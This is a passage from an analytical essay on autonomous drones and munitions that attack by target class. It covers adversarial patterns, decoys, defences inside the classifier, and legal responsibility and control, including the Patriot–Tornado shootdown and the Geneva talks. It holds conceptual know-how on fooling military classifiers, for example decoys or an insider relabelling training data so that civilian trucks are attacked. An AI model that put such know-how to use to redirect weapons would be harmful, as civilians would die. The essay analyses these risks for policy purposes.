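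*Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* cites an older experiment that most clearly shows that an object outside a target class can be classified as part of it. Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle that a network classified as a rifle, though it still looked like a turtle to people. No one has measured how often a bus could be made to classify as a tank in this way, outdoors and from a drone.

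Someone would also need a reason to deceive the classifier. An army that wants to discredit its enemy's drones might put patterns on buses in territory it controls. Turning drones against their own side would be harder, because someone would have to reach that side's vehicles to mark them. An object can also be mistaken for a member of the target class without any malice, like the truck with the welded cage.

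### Decoys in Kosovo and Ukraine

Decoys are older than neural networks, and they fool people too. During NATO's bombing campaign over Kosovo in 1999, Yugoslav forces set out dummy tanks, guns and bridges to deceive pilots, who usually flew above 15,000 feet. At the end of the war, the Pentagon estimated that the campaign had destroyed about 120 tanks. Newsweek's *The Kosovo Cover-Up* (2000) reported that an Air Force team searching the ground could verify only 14.

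Decoys can't explain that whole gap. NATO stood by a later count of 93 tanks, which used evidence besides wrecks, and argued that Yugoslav forces had hauled damaged vehicles away. Some of the missing tanks may have been decoys and others duplicate claims or misses, but the evidence doesn't establish how many were each.

The effectiveness of decoys in Ukraine is also disputed. In August 2022, the Washington Post reported that Ukraine had built wooden copies of the American HIMARS rocket launcher and that these had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles. The figure came from Ukrainian officials, who had an interest in publicizing the decoys' success. Russia had claimed to have destroyed more of the launchers than the United States had sent, which could mean that it was hitting decoys or that it was exaggerating.

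Russia and Ukraine have both used inflatable vehicles as decoys, and satellite images from 2023 showed outlines of bombers painted on the tarmac at Russia's Engels air base. Russian crews also laid car tires on the wings of real bombers there. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that the tires made it hard for computer vision models to recognize an aircraft. If she was right, a crew can hide an aircraft from a classifier using materials already at the airfield, without access to the classifier itself.

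A decoy only has to match the target profile to work against an autonomous weapon. It may look absurd to a person if it has the outline or heat that the software uses to identify targets. A cheap transmitter that copies a radar's pulses can likewise decoy an anti-radar munition.

In the model that Jacques used for wide-area search, a munition has a 90 percent chance of attacking the tank in an area with one tank and five other vehicles. If the defenders add five decoys, and the classifier labels each one "armored vehicle" as reliably as it does a real one, that chance falls to 19 percent. Each decoy draws as many attacks as about 47 ordinary vehicles would.

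The decoys also lower the chance that the munition attacks one of the five ordinary vehicles, from 5 percent to just under 2 percent, because it usually attacks a decoy instead. Decoys in open country can therefore protect civilian traffic, but the same decoys on a village street would draw about four-fifths of the munitions into the village.

### Defenses inside the classifier

The most direct defense is adversarial training. The designers use an attack program to alter the training images in whatever way most increases the network's errors, then train the network to label the altered images correctly. Yan and Yin say this is an effective defense, including when an enemy has obtained the model or transfers attacks from another one. But the usual version limits the attack program to changes that a person would hardly notice, whereas a crew can repaint a whole vehicle.

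Designers can add known camouflage patterns to the training images, but the enemy can then compute a new pattern that works against the retrained network. Yan and Yin describe such adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows the defense and designs around it. Training the network to detect tanks under unusual patterns may also cause it to report tanks where there are only patterns, so the weapon would miss fewer targets but breach its target-class limit more often.

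Certified robustness is meant to end this contest by proving that no change below a certain size can alter the label. In randomized smoothing, the software adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes the most common label. Let σ be the strength of the noise, *p*_A the share of copies that get the most common label and *p*_B the share that get the runner-up. The label then can't change as long as the total change to the image, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes to all its color values, stays below

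*R* = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(*p*_A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*_B))

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. In practice, the software estimates the two shares from samples, so the guarantee holds only with high probability.

Suppose color values run from 0 to 1, σ is 0.5, and the shares are 99 and 1 percent. Then *R* is about 1.16, which covers a change of about 0.003 to every color value in an image of 224 by 224 pixels. But turning a single pixel from black to white is a change of √3, or about 1.73, which is outside the guarantee, so this kind of certification gives almost no assurance about how the classifier will label a painted truck.

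Certified defenses against patches fit the problem better. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) covers different parts of an image in turn, with enough positions that at least one cover must hide the whole patch, and compares the resulting labels. On a standard test of everyday pictures, it could guarantee the correct label for 62 percent of images against any square patch covering 2 percent of the picture. If such a guarantee held for a picture of a bus, no sticker of that size could make the classifier label it a tank. The guarantee wouldn't apply to a larger sticker or to a pattern covering the whole vehicle.

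Shrestha and colleagues did not test their decals against any defense. They suggest that printable decals may be harder to detect than the patches researchers usually use to test defenses, because the decals contain less fine detail. They also warn that researchers who test a defense without an ordinary decal for comparison would credit it with removing effects that any large sticker would have caused.

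The other main option is to combine sensors. Printed vinyl that confuses a camera may do little to change a vehicle's radar echo, so the deceiver has to fool both sensors. How much this helps depends on the rule for combining their readings. Suppose a deceiver can fool the camera 60 percent of the time and the radar 10 percent of the time, independently, whether hiding a tank or disguising a bus.

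| Rule for labeling an object "armored vehicle" | Deceiver hides a tank | Deceiver makes a bus read as a tank |
|---|---|---|
| Either sensor is enough | 6% | 64% |
| Both sensors must agree | 64% | 6% |

A designer who mainly fears missed targets will prefer the first rule, although it makes false members far easier to create. The second rule is much better for a target-class limit, but an army that uses it will miss more camouflaged targets. Many systems use neither rule and feed both sensors into one network, which learns how much weight to give each. If the network has learned to rely mostly on the camera, fooling the camera may be enough to fool the whole system. *SoK* treats attacks on such combined systems as an emerging threat.

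### Who is responsible when a weapon has been deceived

The law of war has long allowed armies to deceive each other. Article 37 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions lists camouflage and decoys among permitted ruses. The article also prohibits perfidy, which means killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by first leading them to believe that the law protects the attacker, as when a soldier feigns surrender and then shoots.

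Disguising a civilian bus as a tank doesn't fit well under the rule against perfidy, which was written for fighters who falsely claim protection. The disguise instead takes protection away, in practice, from civilians. Other rules in the same treaty are more relevant. They require armies to take constant care to spare civilians in their military operations, and to do what they feasibly can to protect civilians under their control from the effects of attacks. Deliberately drawing a weapon onto a bus would be hard to reconcile with either duty.

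*Is Wearing These Sunglasses an Attack?* (2024), an article by the legal scholar Jonathan Kwik in the International Review of the Red Cross, takes its title from patterned eyewear that can fool face recognition. Kwik argues that countermeasures against military AI make it unclear which side should bear the legal duties of an attacker. He proposes a test based on foreseeable harm to decide when those duties pass to the person who deployed the countermeasure.

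Such a test would allow most of the deception described here. A crew that hides its own tank can't foresee what else, if anything, a drone might attack later. A decoy in a field endangers nobody, but one beside an occupied house foreseeably endangers the people inside. The pattern on the bus is meant to cause an attack on civilians.

There is a good argument for holding the deceiver responsible, because the deceiver chose the victim and may be the only person who knew what would happen. The drone's user may have tested the classifier honestly and had no way to know about the pattern. But the user also chose a weapon that a pattern could redirect, and sent it where nobody would look at the target first. If the deceiver bore all the responsibility, armies would have less reason to build weapons that are hard to fool. In the related case where one side uses civilians as shields, the treaty already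 holds the other side to all its duties toward them.

It therefore makes more sense to hold both sides responsible, each for its own conduct. The user's responsibility grows with what the user knows. The first drone strike on a patterned bus may be an accident that nobody on the user's side could have prevented, but a commander who has read the report on that strike and sends a drone with the same software down the same road can foresee another.

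Deliberate deception would be difficult to prove. The strike may destroy the pattern along with the bus, and the drone's log records only a label and a score. Unless the drone transmitted the image before it hit, investigators may be unable to tell deception from an ordinary false alarm, and each side would have reasons to prefer one explanation.

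## Whether control passes from the approving official to the designer

Because engineers settle what a drone will treat as an armored vehicle before any commander signs an order, it is tempting to conclude that the engineers are really in control. The reasoning takes four steps:

1. The approving official fixes a word, such as "armored vehicle".
2. The classifier fixes which objects fall under the word.
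3. Whoever fixes which objects a weapon attacks controls the attack.
4. Designers fix how the classifier behaves, so the designers control the attack.

If this argument is right, a country that requires a general or a minister to approve each mission is relying on the wrong person as its safeguard. Each of the argument's first three steps is partly true but incomplete.

### What the official decides besides the word

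The official also decides where and when the weapon searches, and which weapon to send. In his discussion paper for Article 36, Moyes contrasts weapons that apply force to a "where and when", such as artillery shells, with weapons that apply force to a "what". With a sensor-driven weapon, the official sets only the area and period within which it may apply force.

A drone therefore attacks objects that are inside the envelope and that the classifier gives the authorized label. The official sets the envelope, and the designers set how the classifier assigns the label. The table applies the hypothetical classifier from earlier, with its two thresholds, to two roads that each carry 1,000 vehicles.

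| Road the official chooses | Threshold the designers choose | Armored vehicles attacked | Other vehicles attacked | Share of attacks that are breaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the front, 50% armored | 0.9 | 350 | 10 | 3% |
| Near the front, 50% armored | 0.5 | 475 | 60 | 11% |
| Highway, 1% armored | 0.9 | 7 | 20 | 74% |
| Highway, 1% armored | 0.5 | 9.5 | 119 | 93% |

The official's choice of road and the designers' choice of threshold both shape the attack. The choice of road changes the share of breaches far more than the choice of threshold does. But with the lower threshold, the weapon attacks six times as many other vehicles, whereas moving from the front to the highway only doubles the number.

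The official may also know the test results. Suppose a tester warns that the classifier labels most caged trucks as armored, and the official still sends the drone to a road where such cages are common. The official has then decided to accept attacks on caged trucks, almost as if the order had named them.

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) summarizes a broader argument along these lines by the military lawyer Mark Roorda. Roorda argues that commanders who follow NATO's targeting procedures will use autonomous weapons only where the weapons behave as the commanders intend, and that commanders who use them elsewhere are clearly responsible. On this view, nobody needs to approve each strike as it happens.

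Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that a person can control a weapon from a distance and in advance, but they doubt that commanders will know enough to do so. They cite Dan Saxon, a former war-crimes prosecutor, who lists what a general would have to consider before launch. The list includes whether the weapon can comply with the law in that setting, whether the staff could switch it off immediately, and whether the enemy could tamper with its software. A general planning an operation in one evening would have to rely on a summary, and a summary that gives a hit rate and a false-alarm rate doesn't show which trucks the classifier gets wrong.

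The first step of the argument therefore understates what officials decide, which is much more than the word for the target class. But they control which objects the classifier counts in that class only to the extent that someone has told them which objects it counts.

### Who decides what the classifier learns

Designers usually work to requirements written by a defense ministry, which also pays for the work and tests the result before accepting it. If the ministry demands a false-alarm rate of 2 percent or less, it has made a decision about breaches of the target-class limit, and the engineers must follow that decision.

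But an acceptance test limits how many mistakes a classifier makes without determining which ones. Suppose the test uses 100 unarmored vehicles and allows the classifier to mislabel two. It could pass while mislabeling any of 4,950 different pairs. One classifier might mislabel two bulldozers and another two caged trucks. The ministry would accept both, even though weapons using them would attack different people.

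An engineer who writes a label definition chooses between such outcomes when deciding whether armored bulldozers count, and can give reasons for the decision. Nobody makes such a choice if the network learns, from images that someone collected for other reasons, that a steel cage raises the score. The engineers have then caused the drone to attack caged trucks without deciding that it should, and they may find out only from a news report.

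People normally hold the maker or the operator of a machine responsible for what it does. In 2004, the philosopher of technology Andreas Matthias argued that neither can fully predict the behavior of a machine that learns, so neither has enough control to be blamed fairly. He called this a responsibility gap. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, defines such gaps as situations in which no moral agent is responsible.

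Matthias's point weakens the argument's conclusion more than the ministry's requirements do. The requirements only add another person who shares control with the designers. But if nobody chose to include caged trucks, the official may have lost control of that part of the attack without the designers gaining it.

### Whether choosing the objects is the same as controlling the attack

An engineer sets the fuze of an anti-vehicle mine to trigger at 150 kilograms, and years later a soldier buries the mine in a farm track, where a tractor sets it off. It would be odd to say that the engineer controlled the explosion, because the engineer did not know that there would be a war, let alone a mine on that track. The designer of a classifier is usually in the same position, not knowing when or where the weapon will be used.

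The third step also assumes that one person fixes which objects a weapon attacks. Sari shows that militaries select targets in stages. NATO staffs start with a pool of candidates and narrow it by applying operational and legal criteria, until some are approved for attack. Sari expects autonomous weapons to take over only tasks near the end of this process. He concludes that even a truly autonomous weapon does not select its targets entirely by itself.

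Merel Ekelhof, a legal scholar who has studied military targeting, similarly concludes that planners, analysts, lawyers and commanders each control part of an attack. A pilot who releases a guided bomb at coordinates that others chose, checked and approved may never see the target, so knowing who released the bomb reveals little about who controls the attack. *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway*, an essay from the Modern War Institute at the US Military Academy, extends the idea to autonomous weapons. It counts the developers, along with the campaign planner who authorized the weapons' use, among the people whose control matters.

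Bode and Watts (2021) studied 28 air defense systems for *Meaning-less Human Control*. They argue that control in the specific situation of use is more decisive than control during research and development. They found that as these systems took over more tasks, their operators changed from active controllers into supervisors with "minimal but impossibly complex roles". In their view, operators need to understand how the system makes targeting decisions and where it is weak, know enough about the situation around them, and be able to question the system's output.

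Ekelhof's account describes military practice better, because no single person has ever controlled everything about an air strike. But when control is divided, planners may approve the area, lawyers the class and engineers the software, and all may do their jobs well without anyone checking whether what the software labels "armored vehicle" matches what the order meant by it. With a guided bomb, analysts check the actual building before the pilot takes off. When a drone searches by category, no one has checked the particular truck before launch, so the match goes unchecked unless someone checks that truck later or has already checked how the software labels that kind of truck.

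### Control by some person or by the right one

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose two conditions for meaningful human control, based on a theory by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. In that theory, people control an action when the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this from a single mind to a group of people and machines.

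The first condition, tracking, requires the whole system to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the relevant facts. The two philosophers explain the part about facts by asking what would happen if the facts were different. For a drone, this means that it would label a truck armored if the truck were armored, and would not otherwise. The drone fails this test for caged trucks. No classifier passes it for every object, so they accept that people will need to set a reasonable level of reliability for each purpose.

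The tracking condition also leaves open whose reasons the weapon must follow. Suppose the designers deliberately include armored bulldozers, because armies usually want to destroy them, but the commander wants to spare the ones clearing rubble on a particular road. The drone reliably attacks the bulldozers. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow that a system can be under meaningful human control if it follows the reasons of others, such as designers or legislators, instead of those of the person who deploys it. They could reply that in a war the commander's reasons are the relevant ones. That seems right, but it is a principle about who should command armed forces, which the tracking condition does not include.

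The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case in which the programmers know the weapon's limits but assume that commanders will make the moral decisions, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody in this case meets the condition, even though nobody is malicious and the two groups together have all the necessary knowledge.

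Target-class limits make it likely that the engineer and the commander will mean different things by the same term. The words "armored vehicle" appear both on the engineer's screen and in the commander's order, so neither person has an obvious reason to ask what the other means by them.

In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow argued that a war can be fought justly only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it. He argued that neither the programmer, the commander nor the machine can fairly be held responsible when a weapon is sufficiently autonomous, and that using such weapons would therefore be unethical. However, Sparrow was writing about machines that make choices in a much fuller sense than a drone that compares a score with a threshold.

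With such a drone, many apparent gaps in responsibility disappear when we look at earlier decisions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use the example of a drunk driver, who cannot control the car at the moment of the crash but is responsible for having chosen to drink before driving. An official who signs without asking what the label covers is in a similar position, and so is a designer who knows about the cages and tells nobody. The designer also has a duty to make the official's questions answerable. A gap remains if everyone asked and tested as carefully as could be expected and the cages still came as a surprise.

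Assigning responsibility does not restore control, though. A ministry can make the commander answer for every strike, but that won't help the commander make the drone spare a particular truck. It may also put the blame on people who could do little. Bode and Watts discuss the Iranian air defense unit that shot down a Ukrainian airliner in January 2020, killing 176 people. Iranian officials blamed human error, but the operator had about ten seconds to interpret the data and had tried and failed to reach superiors for approval.

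### An update under a standing authorization

On March 1, a general signs a standing authorization that lets drones attack armored vehicles on one stretch of highway every night for a month. On March 10, the manufacturer sends out a new version of the classifier. Soldiers had complained that the drones ignored pickups with steel plates welded to their sides, so the engineers added several thousand pictures of such pickups, labeled "armored vehicle", to the training data.

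Suppose that 20 tanks and troop carriers and 50 plated pickups use the road each night. Both versions recognize 95 percent of the tanks and carriers, but the old version labels 4 percent of the pickups as armored and the new version labels 90 percent. The drones attack 21 of these vehicles on the night of March 9 with the old version and 64 on the night of March 11 with the new one, although the general has signed nothing in between.

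Whether anyone has enlarged the mission depends on which vehicles the order refers to. If the general meant any vehicle with armor, the plated pickups were always authorized targets, and the engineers corrected a fault that had kept the drones from carrying out the order as intended. If the general meant only tanks and troop carriers, the authorization hasn't widened, and the update has caused 43 more breaches of it a night.

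A third possibility is that "armored vehicle" in the order means whatever the software labels an armored vehicle. On that reading, the engineers amended the general's order when they changed what the software labels that way. No sensible general would write such an order, but the drone carries out every order this way. So the engineers enlarged the mission in practice, even if the authorization stayed the same.

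The engineers could fairly object that they didn't order any attacks and may never have heard of this highway. The technician who installed the update was following a maintenance schedule. The general could object that nobody mentioned pickups. All of this may be true, and it is the split that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe, spread over ten days. A legal review of the modified weapon might catch the change, and an authorization tied to one software version would lapse when the update arrived. Without either safeguard, the general's authorization covers software that did not exist when the general signed it.

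Article 36 proposed prohibiting weapons that could change the conditions under which they apply force. That would rule out a drone that kept learning during its mission and rewrote its own target profile. It is less clear whether the prohibition would cover the pickups, since people changed the profile between missions, but the effect on the general is much the same in both cases.

Militaries have long experience with a similar problem in electronic warfare. When an enemy radar starts using a new mode, specialists analyze recordings of its signal, add or widen an entry in the emitter library, test the new file and send it to the units that use it. The US Air Force does much of this work at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. If the file is for an anti-radar weapon and the entry is wide enough to match an airport radar, the specialists have expanded what the weapon will attack, even though the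 orders for using it can stay the same.

This practice shows that an update need not take control away from the military. The specialists are often military staff with a chain of command above them, and an officer can compare the old and new entries line by line. Nobody can compare two versions of a trained network that way, and adding pictures of pickups to the training data can change how the network labels vans. To detect such changes, testers have to run both versions on the same images and compare the labels, and they will only find changes in the kinds of vehicles they thought to include.

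### What a hold on updates means for civilian control

Civilian control of the military means an elected government decides when and against whom its armed forces use violence. A contractor who can send updates directly to weapons has some of that power without holding any office. The contractor can widen or narrow the target class within missions the military has already approved, but can't start a mission, since someone in the military still has to authorize and launch the drones.

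Narrowing the target class can be as serious a loss of control as widening it. A company that disapproved of a campaign could make its drones ignore certain trucks, or it could stop sending updates. The classifier would then get worse each month as the enemy adopted new cages and paint, and the government might have to accept the company's terms to keep its weapons working. A foreign supplier, or the foreign government that licenses its exports, would have the same leverage.

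Companies already take positions on such questions. A source close to Perennial Autonomy told Janes that the company did not support fully autonomous target selection. Many people would approve of this policy on how armies may use its products, but it is a private company's decision about a matter that governments normally settle.

A single insider could do something similar in secret. An engineer with access to the training data could relabel a few hundred pictures so that the classifier treats one make of truck as armored. If the make is rare, the false-alarm rate in the acceptance test would barely rise, and testers might attribute the increase to chance. The drones would then attack those trucks under a valid order. Changing the order instead would require the insider to forge a general's signature or corrupt the general's staff.

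The four-step argument therefore works best when an insider deliberately controls updates. The insider knows which objects the change will add, intends that result, and may also know where the army is fighting, which removes most objections to the third step.

### The Patriot and the Tornado

Early on March 23, 2003, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members. The battery's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the Royal Air Force's Board of Inquiry, is the fullest public account.

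Patriot identified hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics. These included speed, range, altitude and angle of descent, according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. According to the Board, the criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they were based on the many types available worldwide. The Tornado met them as it began its descent toward its base. The Board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. Bode and Watts point out, however, that overly precise criteria can miss a real missile flying slightly slower or at a different angle.

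Neither the British Board's summary nor the Defense Science Board's public summary identifies who set the criteria, and the full American report is classified. The British summary refers only to criteria "programmed into the Patriot computer". Ivor Caplin (2004), then a British defense minister, used similar wording in a statement to Parliament. The manufacturer, the US Army or both could have set the criteria. The Board describes criteria that people programmed, so someone could in principle have read them before the war, although Bode and Watts write that the targeting algorithm was trained on a data set.

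The crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when their radar screen showed a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming directly toward them. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighboring battery and could not see the wider picture of aircraft in the area. The Board thought they would have been more likely to recognize the track as friendly with a better picture.

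The system sent a coded query to the aircraft and got no reply. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, most probably a loss of power, and the cockpit might not have displayed it. The battery could send the encrypted query, Mode 4, and a reply to it would have prevented both the classification and the attack. But nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, a simpler query that all coalition aircraft used. The Board concluded that the missing codes made the accident more likely, although a transponder without power would presumably not have answered either query.

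The lack of a reply was one of the characteristics Patriot used to identify a hostile missile. It had helped produce the symbol on the crew's screen, so it was not an independent check on that symbol, though the crew may have seen it as confirmation.

The crew had about one minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and it had focused on generic threats instead of Iraqi ones or false alarms. The Board found that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. They fired within their rules of engagement. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the American investigation also found that they had followed existing procedures.

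The Defense Science Board describes a mismatch between Patriot's design and the war in Iraq. The system's largely automatic operation would have suited heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq it faced nine ballistic missiles and some 41,000 coalition flights. With 60 batteries deployed, even a very unlikely error had millions of chances to occur. Commanders who knew these numbers, which the system's designers could not have known, still sent it into that airspace.

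This case counts against the strong version of the argument, that the designer controls the attack. The Board listed the classification criteria as one of eight contributory factors. Others included the rules of engagement, the crew's training and the routes that planners had given to returning aircraft, all of which commanders or their staffs could have changed without touching the software. According to Bode and Watts, new rules after the two Patriot shootdowns required specific approval from the Air Force before a battery could engage. This order took control back from the software, though one critic said that it "took Patriot out of the fight", because ballistic missiles leave so little time.

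The case also doesn't support the view that the people who gave the orders and pressed the button were in control. The crew had a veto but lacked nearly everything Bode and Watts think an operator needs to use one well. They had been trained to trust the system more than to question it, could see little of the airspace, and had a minute to act. Whoever set the criteria had determined long before that a jet descending toward its base could appear on the screen as a missile.

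### What is left of the argument

The argument holds in a narrower form. Designers control the boundary of the target class to the extent that they chose it, and officials control where, when and under what rules the weapon applies it. Officials can share control of the boundary if they know what falls inside it and can respond by changing the order or withholding the weapon. If they don't know, they have approved a class whose contents were decided by someone else or by no one.

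How much this matters depends on the weapon. With Patriot, an official who distrusted the criteria could require another approval before each launch, because there was a crew to ask for it. With a drone that has no link and no crew, the official controls only the area, the hours, the number of strikes and whether to send it at all. Those powers are still substantial. The general in the example decided that drones would hunt on that highway every night in March, and could have called them back. But the engineers added plated pickups to the targets without asking the general.

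## What law and policy say about limits on types of target

The general who signed the March order for the highway has the same legal duties whatever software version the drones carry. The main one, in Article 57(2)(a)(i) of the 1977 Additional Protocol I, applies to anyone who plans an attack or decides to launch it. They must take all feasible steps to verify that the targets are military objectives and that the treaty doesn't otherwise protect them. Sari treats this duty as customary law, which also binds states outside the treaty, such as the United States and Türkiye.

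A strike can meet either the duty or a target-class limit without meeting both. If an order allows attacks only on armored vehicles, an attack on an enemy army's unarmored supply truck breaches the order but may be lawful. An attack on an armored ambulance complies with the wording of the order but is normally illegal.

Rules about types of target can limit which classes an official may name in an order, or they can govern how well the classifier recognizes those classes. Limits on orders can stop an official from sending drones after gas stations, but a drone that labels a bus as a tank has to be addressed by a rule about the classifier's performance.

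### How sure an attacker has to be

The treaty's drafters considered an absolute duty to identify every target correctly but rejected it as unrealistic. They instead required what is feasible, meaning what is practicable given the circumstances, including humanitarian and military considerations. A mistaken strike is therefore not automatically a violation.

States disagree about how certain an attacker must be that a target is lawful. According to Sari's survey of military manuals, Norway requires that it be more likely than not. France and Spain require reasonable certainty, Britain gives the target the benefit of the doubt only where doubt is substantial, and the United States requires an honest belief that rests on more than speculation. Sari thinks a fixed threshold is a mistake, because the certainty needed depends on the military advantage and on the risk from misidentifying the target.

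If the drone's classifier has a hit rate of 95 percent and a false-alarm rate of 2 percent, 98 percent of the objects it labels "armored vehicle" on the road near the front really are armored vehicles, compared with only 32 percent on the highway. If the other vehicles on both roads are civilian, the label alone would meet Norway's standard near the front but not on the highway, even though the drone's score could be 0.97 in both places.

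A standard of certainty therefore tests the classifier's performance only if someone combines the error rates with an estimate of the local traffic. An official who reads the classifier's score as a probability would wrongly conclude that both roads meet the standard.

### Whether verification can be complete before launch

Since users can't know in advance what the weapon will strike, the ICRC concludes that commanders must assess beforehand whether every possible strike would be lawful, across the whole area and for as long as the weapon is active, allowing for foreseeable changes. It holds that people cannot delegate these legal determinations to a machine. It considers this assessment possible only under strict constraints that reduce the number of possible outcomes.

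Sari argues that nobody can finish verifying a target at that point, because the duty to verify applies to the particular object the weapon will attack. Knowing that mobile rocket launchers are military objectives doesn't establish whether the object in front of the sensor is a launcher or a lorry. He cites the appeal of Dragomir Milošević, a Bosnian Serb general convicted over the siege of Sarajevo. The judges refused to judge the lawfulness of attacks by the character of the zones where they took place, and required civilian and military targets to be distinguished case by case.

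Sari divides verification into four elements. Information gathering means finding out what the object is and what is going on around it. Reliability assessment means judging how far to trust that information. Legal characterization means deciding whether the object counts as a military objective. Individuation means confirming that the object about to be struck is the one examined in the other steps.

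Sari then works out who performs each element for two weapons, one modeled on Harpy and the other on the SPICE-250, a guided bomb from the Israeli company Rafael that recognizes targets with a camera and machine-learning software. A pilot normally assigns a target to each SPICE-250, but Sari imagines a version that searches an area for several classes of target.

| Element | Weapon modeled on Harpy | Searching weapon modeled on the SPICE-250 |
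|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | People build the signature library; the weapon detects emissions | People build the target profiles; the weapon searches for and detects objects |
| Reliability assessment | People set the required certainty; the weapon tests each match against it | The same, but with features the software has learned |
| Legal characterization | People, before launch, for the whole class | People, before launch, for each class |
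| Individuation | The weapon | The weapon, which also ranks targets and tracks the chosen one until impact |

Sari considers Harpy's role modest because the weapon confirms a target by the feature that defines the class, which he calls "the hostile emission". This seems too generous, since an airport radar's signal can match the same entry in the weapon's library as a hostile radar's. He is more cautious about the camera-guided weapon, which relies on learned features that are only proxies for the legally relevant ones.

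The division also hides a problem with assessing reliability. When NATO staff prepare a target, they check the accuracy of the intelligence and the credibility of its sources before lawyers and commanders validate the target. Denmark's manual calls for several types of information, preferably independent of each other. A drone that relies only on its classifier has no second source. It assesses reliability and individuates the target in a single operation, so both fail when the classifier is confidently wrong.

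In Sari's reading, Article 57 doesn't reserve any of the four tasks for people, although people remain bound by the duty. If a human could feasibly verify the target with more confidence than the machine, the duty requires the human to do it, other things being equal. Otherwise, a commander may leave verification to a weapon that can do it well enough, if the military benefit outweighs the likely humanitarian harm. Sari adds that if people had to complete every legal assessment before launch, no autonomous weapon could be lawful, which the ICRC itself doesn't claim.

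The ICRC could reply that it asks only for a forecast, which a commander can make without identifying each target. If a weapon attacks only warships in a stretch of sea that civilian vessels avoid, the commander can reasonably judge all its possible strikes together. Sari has the better argument about the wording, since the treaty refers to "the objectives to be attacked". But the two positions differ less in practice, because Sari allows delegation only to a weapon that performs well enough, and people have to establish that before they launch it. On either view, an official who names a class without asking how the classifier handles local traffic has probably not done everything feasible.

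Even when the target has been verified, the rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. A tank in an empty field and a tank beside a school belong to the same class, so naming the class doesn't help to apply the rule. Sari suggests that the weapon could send its data back to a person, assess proportionality itself, or break off the attack whenever it detects a risk to civilians. He doubts that current software could make the assessment, and breaking off would severely limit the weapon's usefulness.

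### Whether a class can be a "specific military objective"

Article 51(4)(a) of the same treaty prohibits attacks that are not directed at a specific military objective. It is unclear whether "armored vehicles on this highway tonight" is specific enough.

The answer depends partly on when the attack begins. In a 2021 report that Sari cites, researchers at SIPRI, a Stockholm peace research institute, write that it might begin when the user activates the weapon, when the weapon identifies a potential target, or when it selects that target for the use of force. If the attack begins at selection, the drone has a particular vehicle in view, and the order doesn't have to name one. If it begins at activation, which Sari takes to be the ICRC's position, there is no particular vehicle yet. The class would then have to count as the specific objective, or the attack would be illegal from the start.

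A class might be specific enough when the area is small, the time is short and nearly everything that matches is military. This is much harder to argue for the highway, where two out of three vehicles the drone attacks are outside the class. The burned-out tank illustrates an argument Sari cites from the Dutch lawyer Frits Kalshoven, that commanders can't rely only on abstract categories because the definition of a military objective depends on the circumstances at the time.

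If the specificity of a target description depends on what else is on the road, then meeting the rule depends on both the description's wording and the classifier's accuracy. The same wording could be specific enough for an accurate classifier but too vague for a poor one.

### Objects that are military by nature

Under Article 52(2), an object can be a military objective by its nature, location, purpose or use. A warship is a military objective by nature. A civilian van carrying ammunition is one by use, and it stops being one when it returns to civilian use. The ICRC argues that generalized target profiles are badly suited to objects that are military by purpose or use, because their status depends on subtle cues from the surroundings.

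In a working paper for the last round of talks in Geneva, the ICRC (2026) recommended a binding provision that would restrict autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature. It also recommended a ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly.

The restriction would narrow what an official could authorize. It would rule out propane tanks at a gas station, the apparent target class in Zaporizhzhia, because they are military only by use, if at all. It would probably also exclude many civilian pickups with steel plates welded to their sides, although a government could argue that the plates had turned them into military vehicles. A sensor would have some chance of recognizing the remaining classes, such as warships, because their appearance does not depend on what they are doing. It may be unable to distinguish a van full of ammunition from any other van.

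But this is a rule about words. An order to attack tanks would satisfy it however often the classifier mislabeled buses.

### Types of target in the Geneva talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties. Most of the recent work took place in a Group of Governmental Experts, which decides by consensus. The group concluded in its 2023 report that states should limit the types of targets these weapons can engage, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

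From 2024 the group worked on a draft that its chair, Robert in den Bosch, revised after each round. The December 2025 version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), has a clause on keeping a weapon's effects foreseeable and under control. Under this clause, states should restrict the scale of an operation, including the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. A limit on target types helps make effects foreseeable only if the weapon's classifier keeps to the named class.

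The December draft defined autonomous weapons as systems that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention, and added that a system still counts when an operator sets the parameters of its targets. Naming a class of target therefore does not take a weapon out of the definition. If it did, a state could avoid every rule in the text by writing "armored vehicles" in its orders.

Some delegations objected in March 2026 that this could include existing homing missiles. The June version therefore excluded a system when the personnel responsible for an attack determine "the specific target or group of targets" that it will engage. A loose reading of "group of targets" could cover all the armored vehicles on a highway, which would reopen the loophole.

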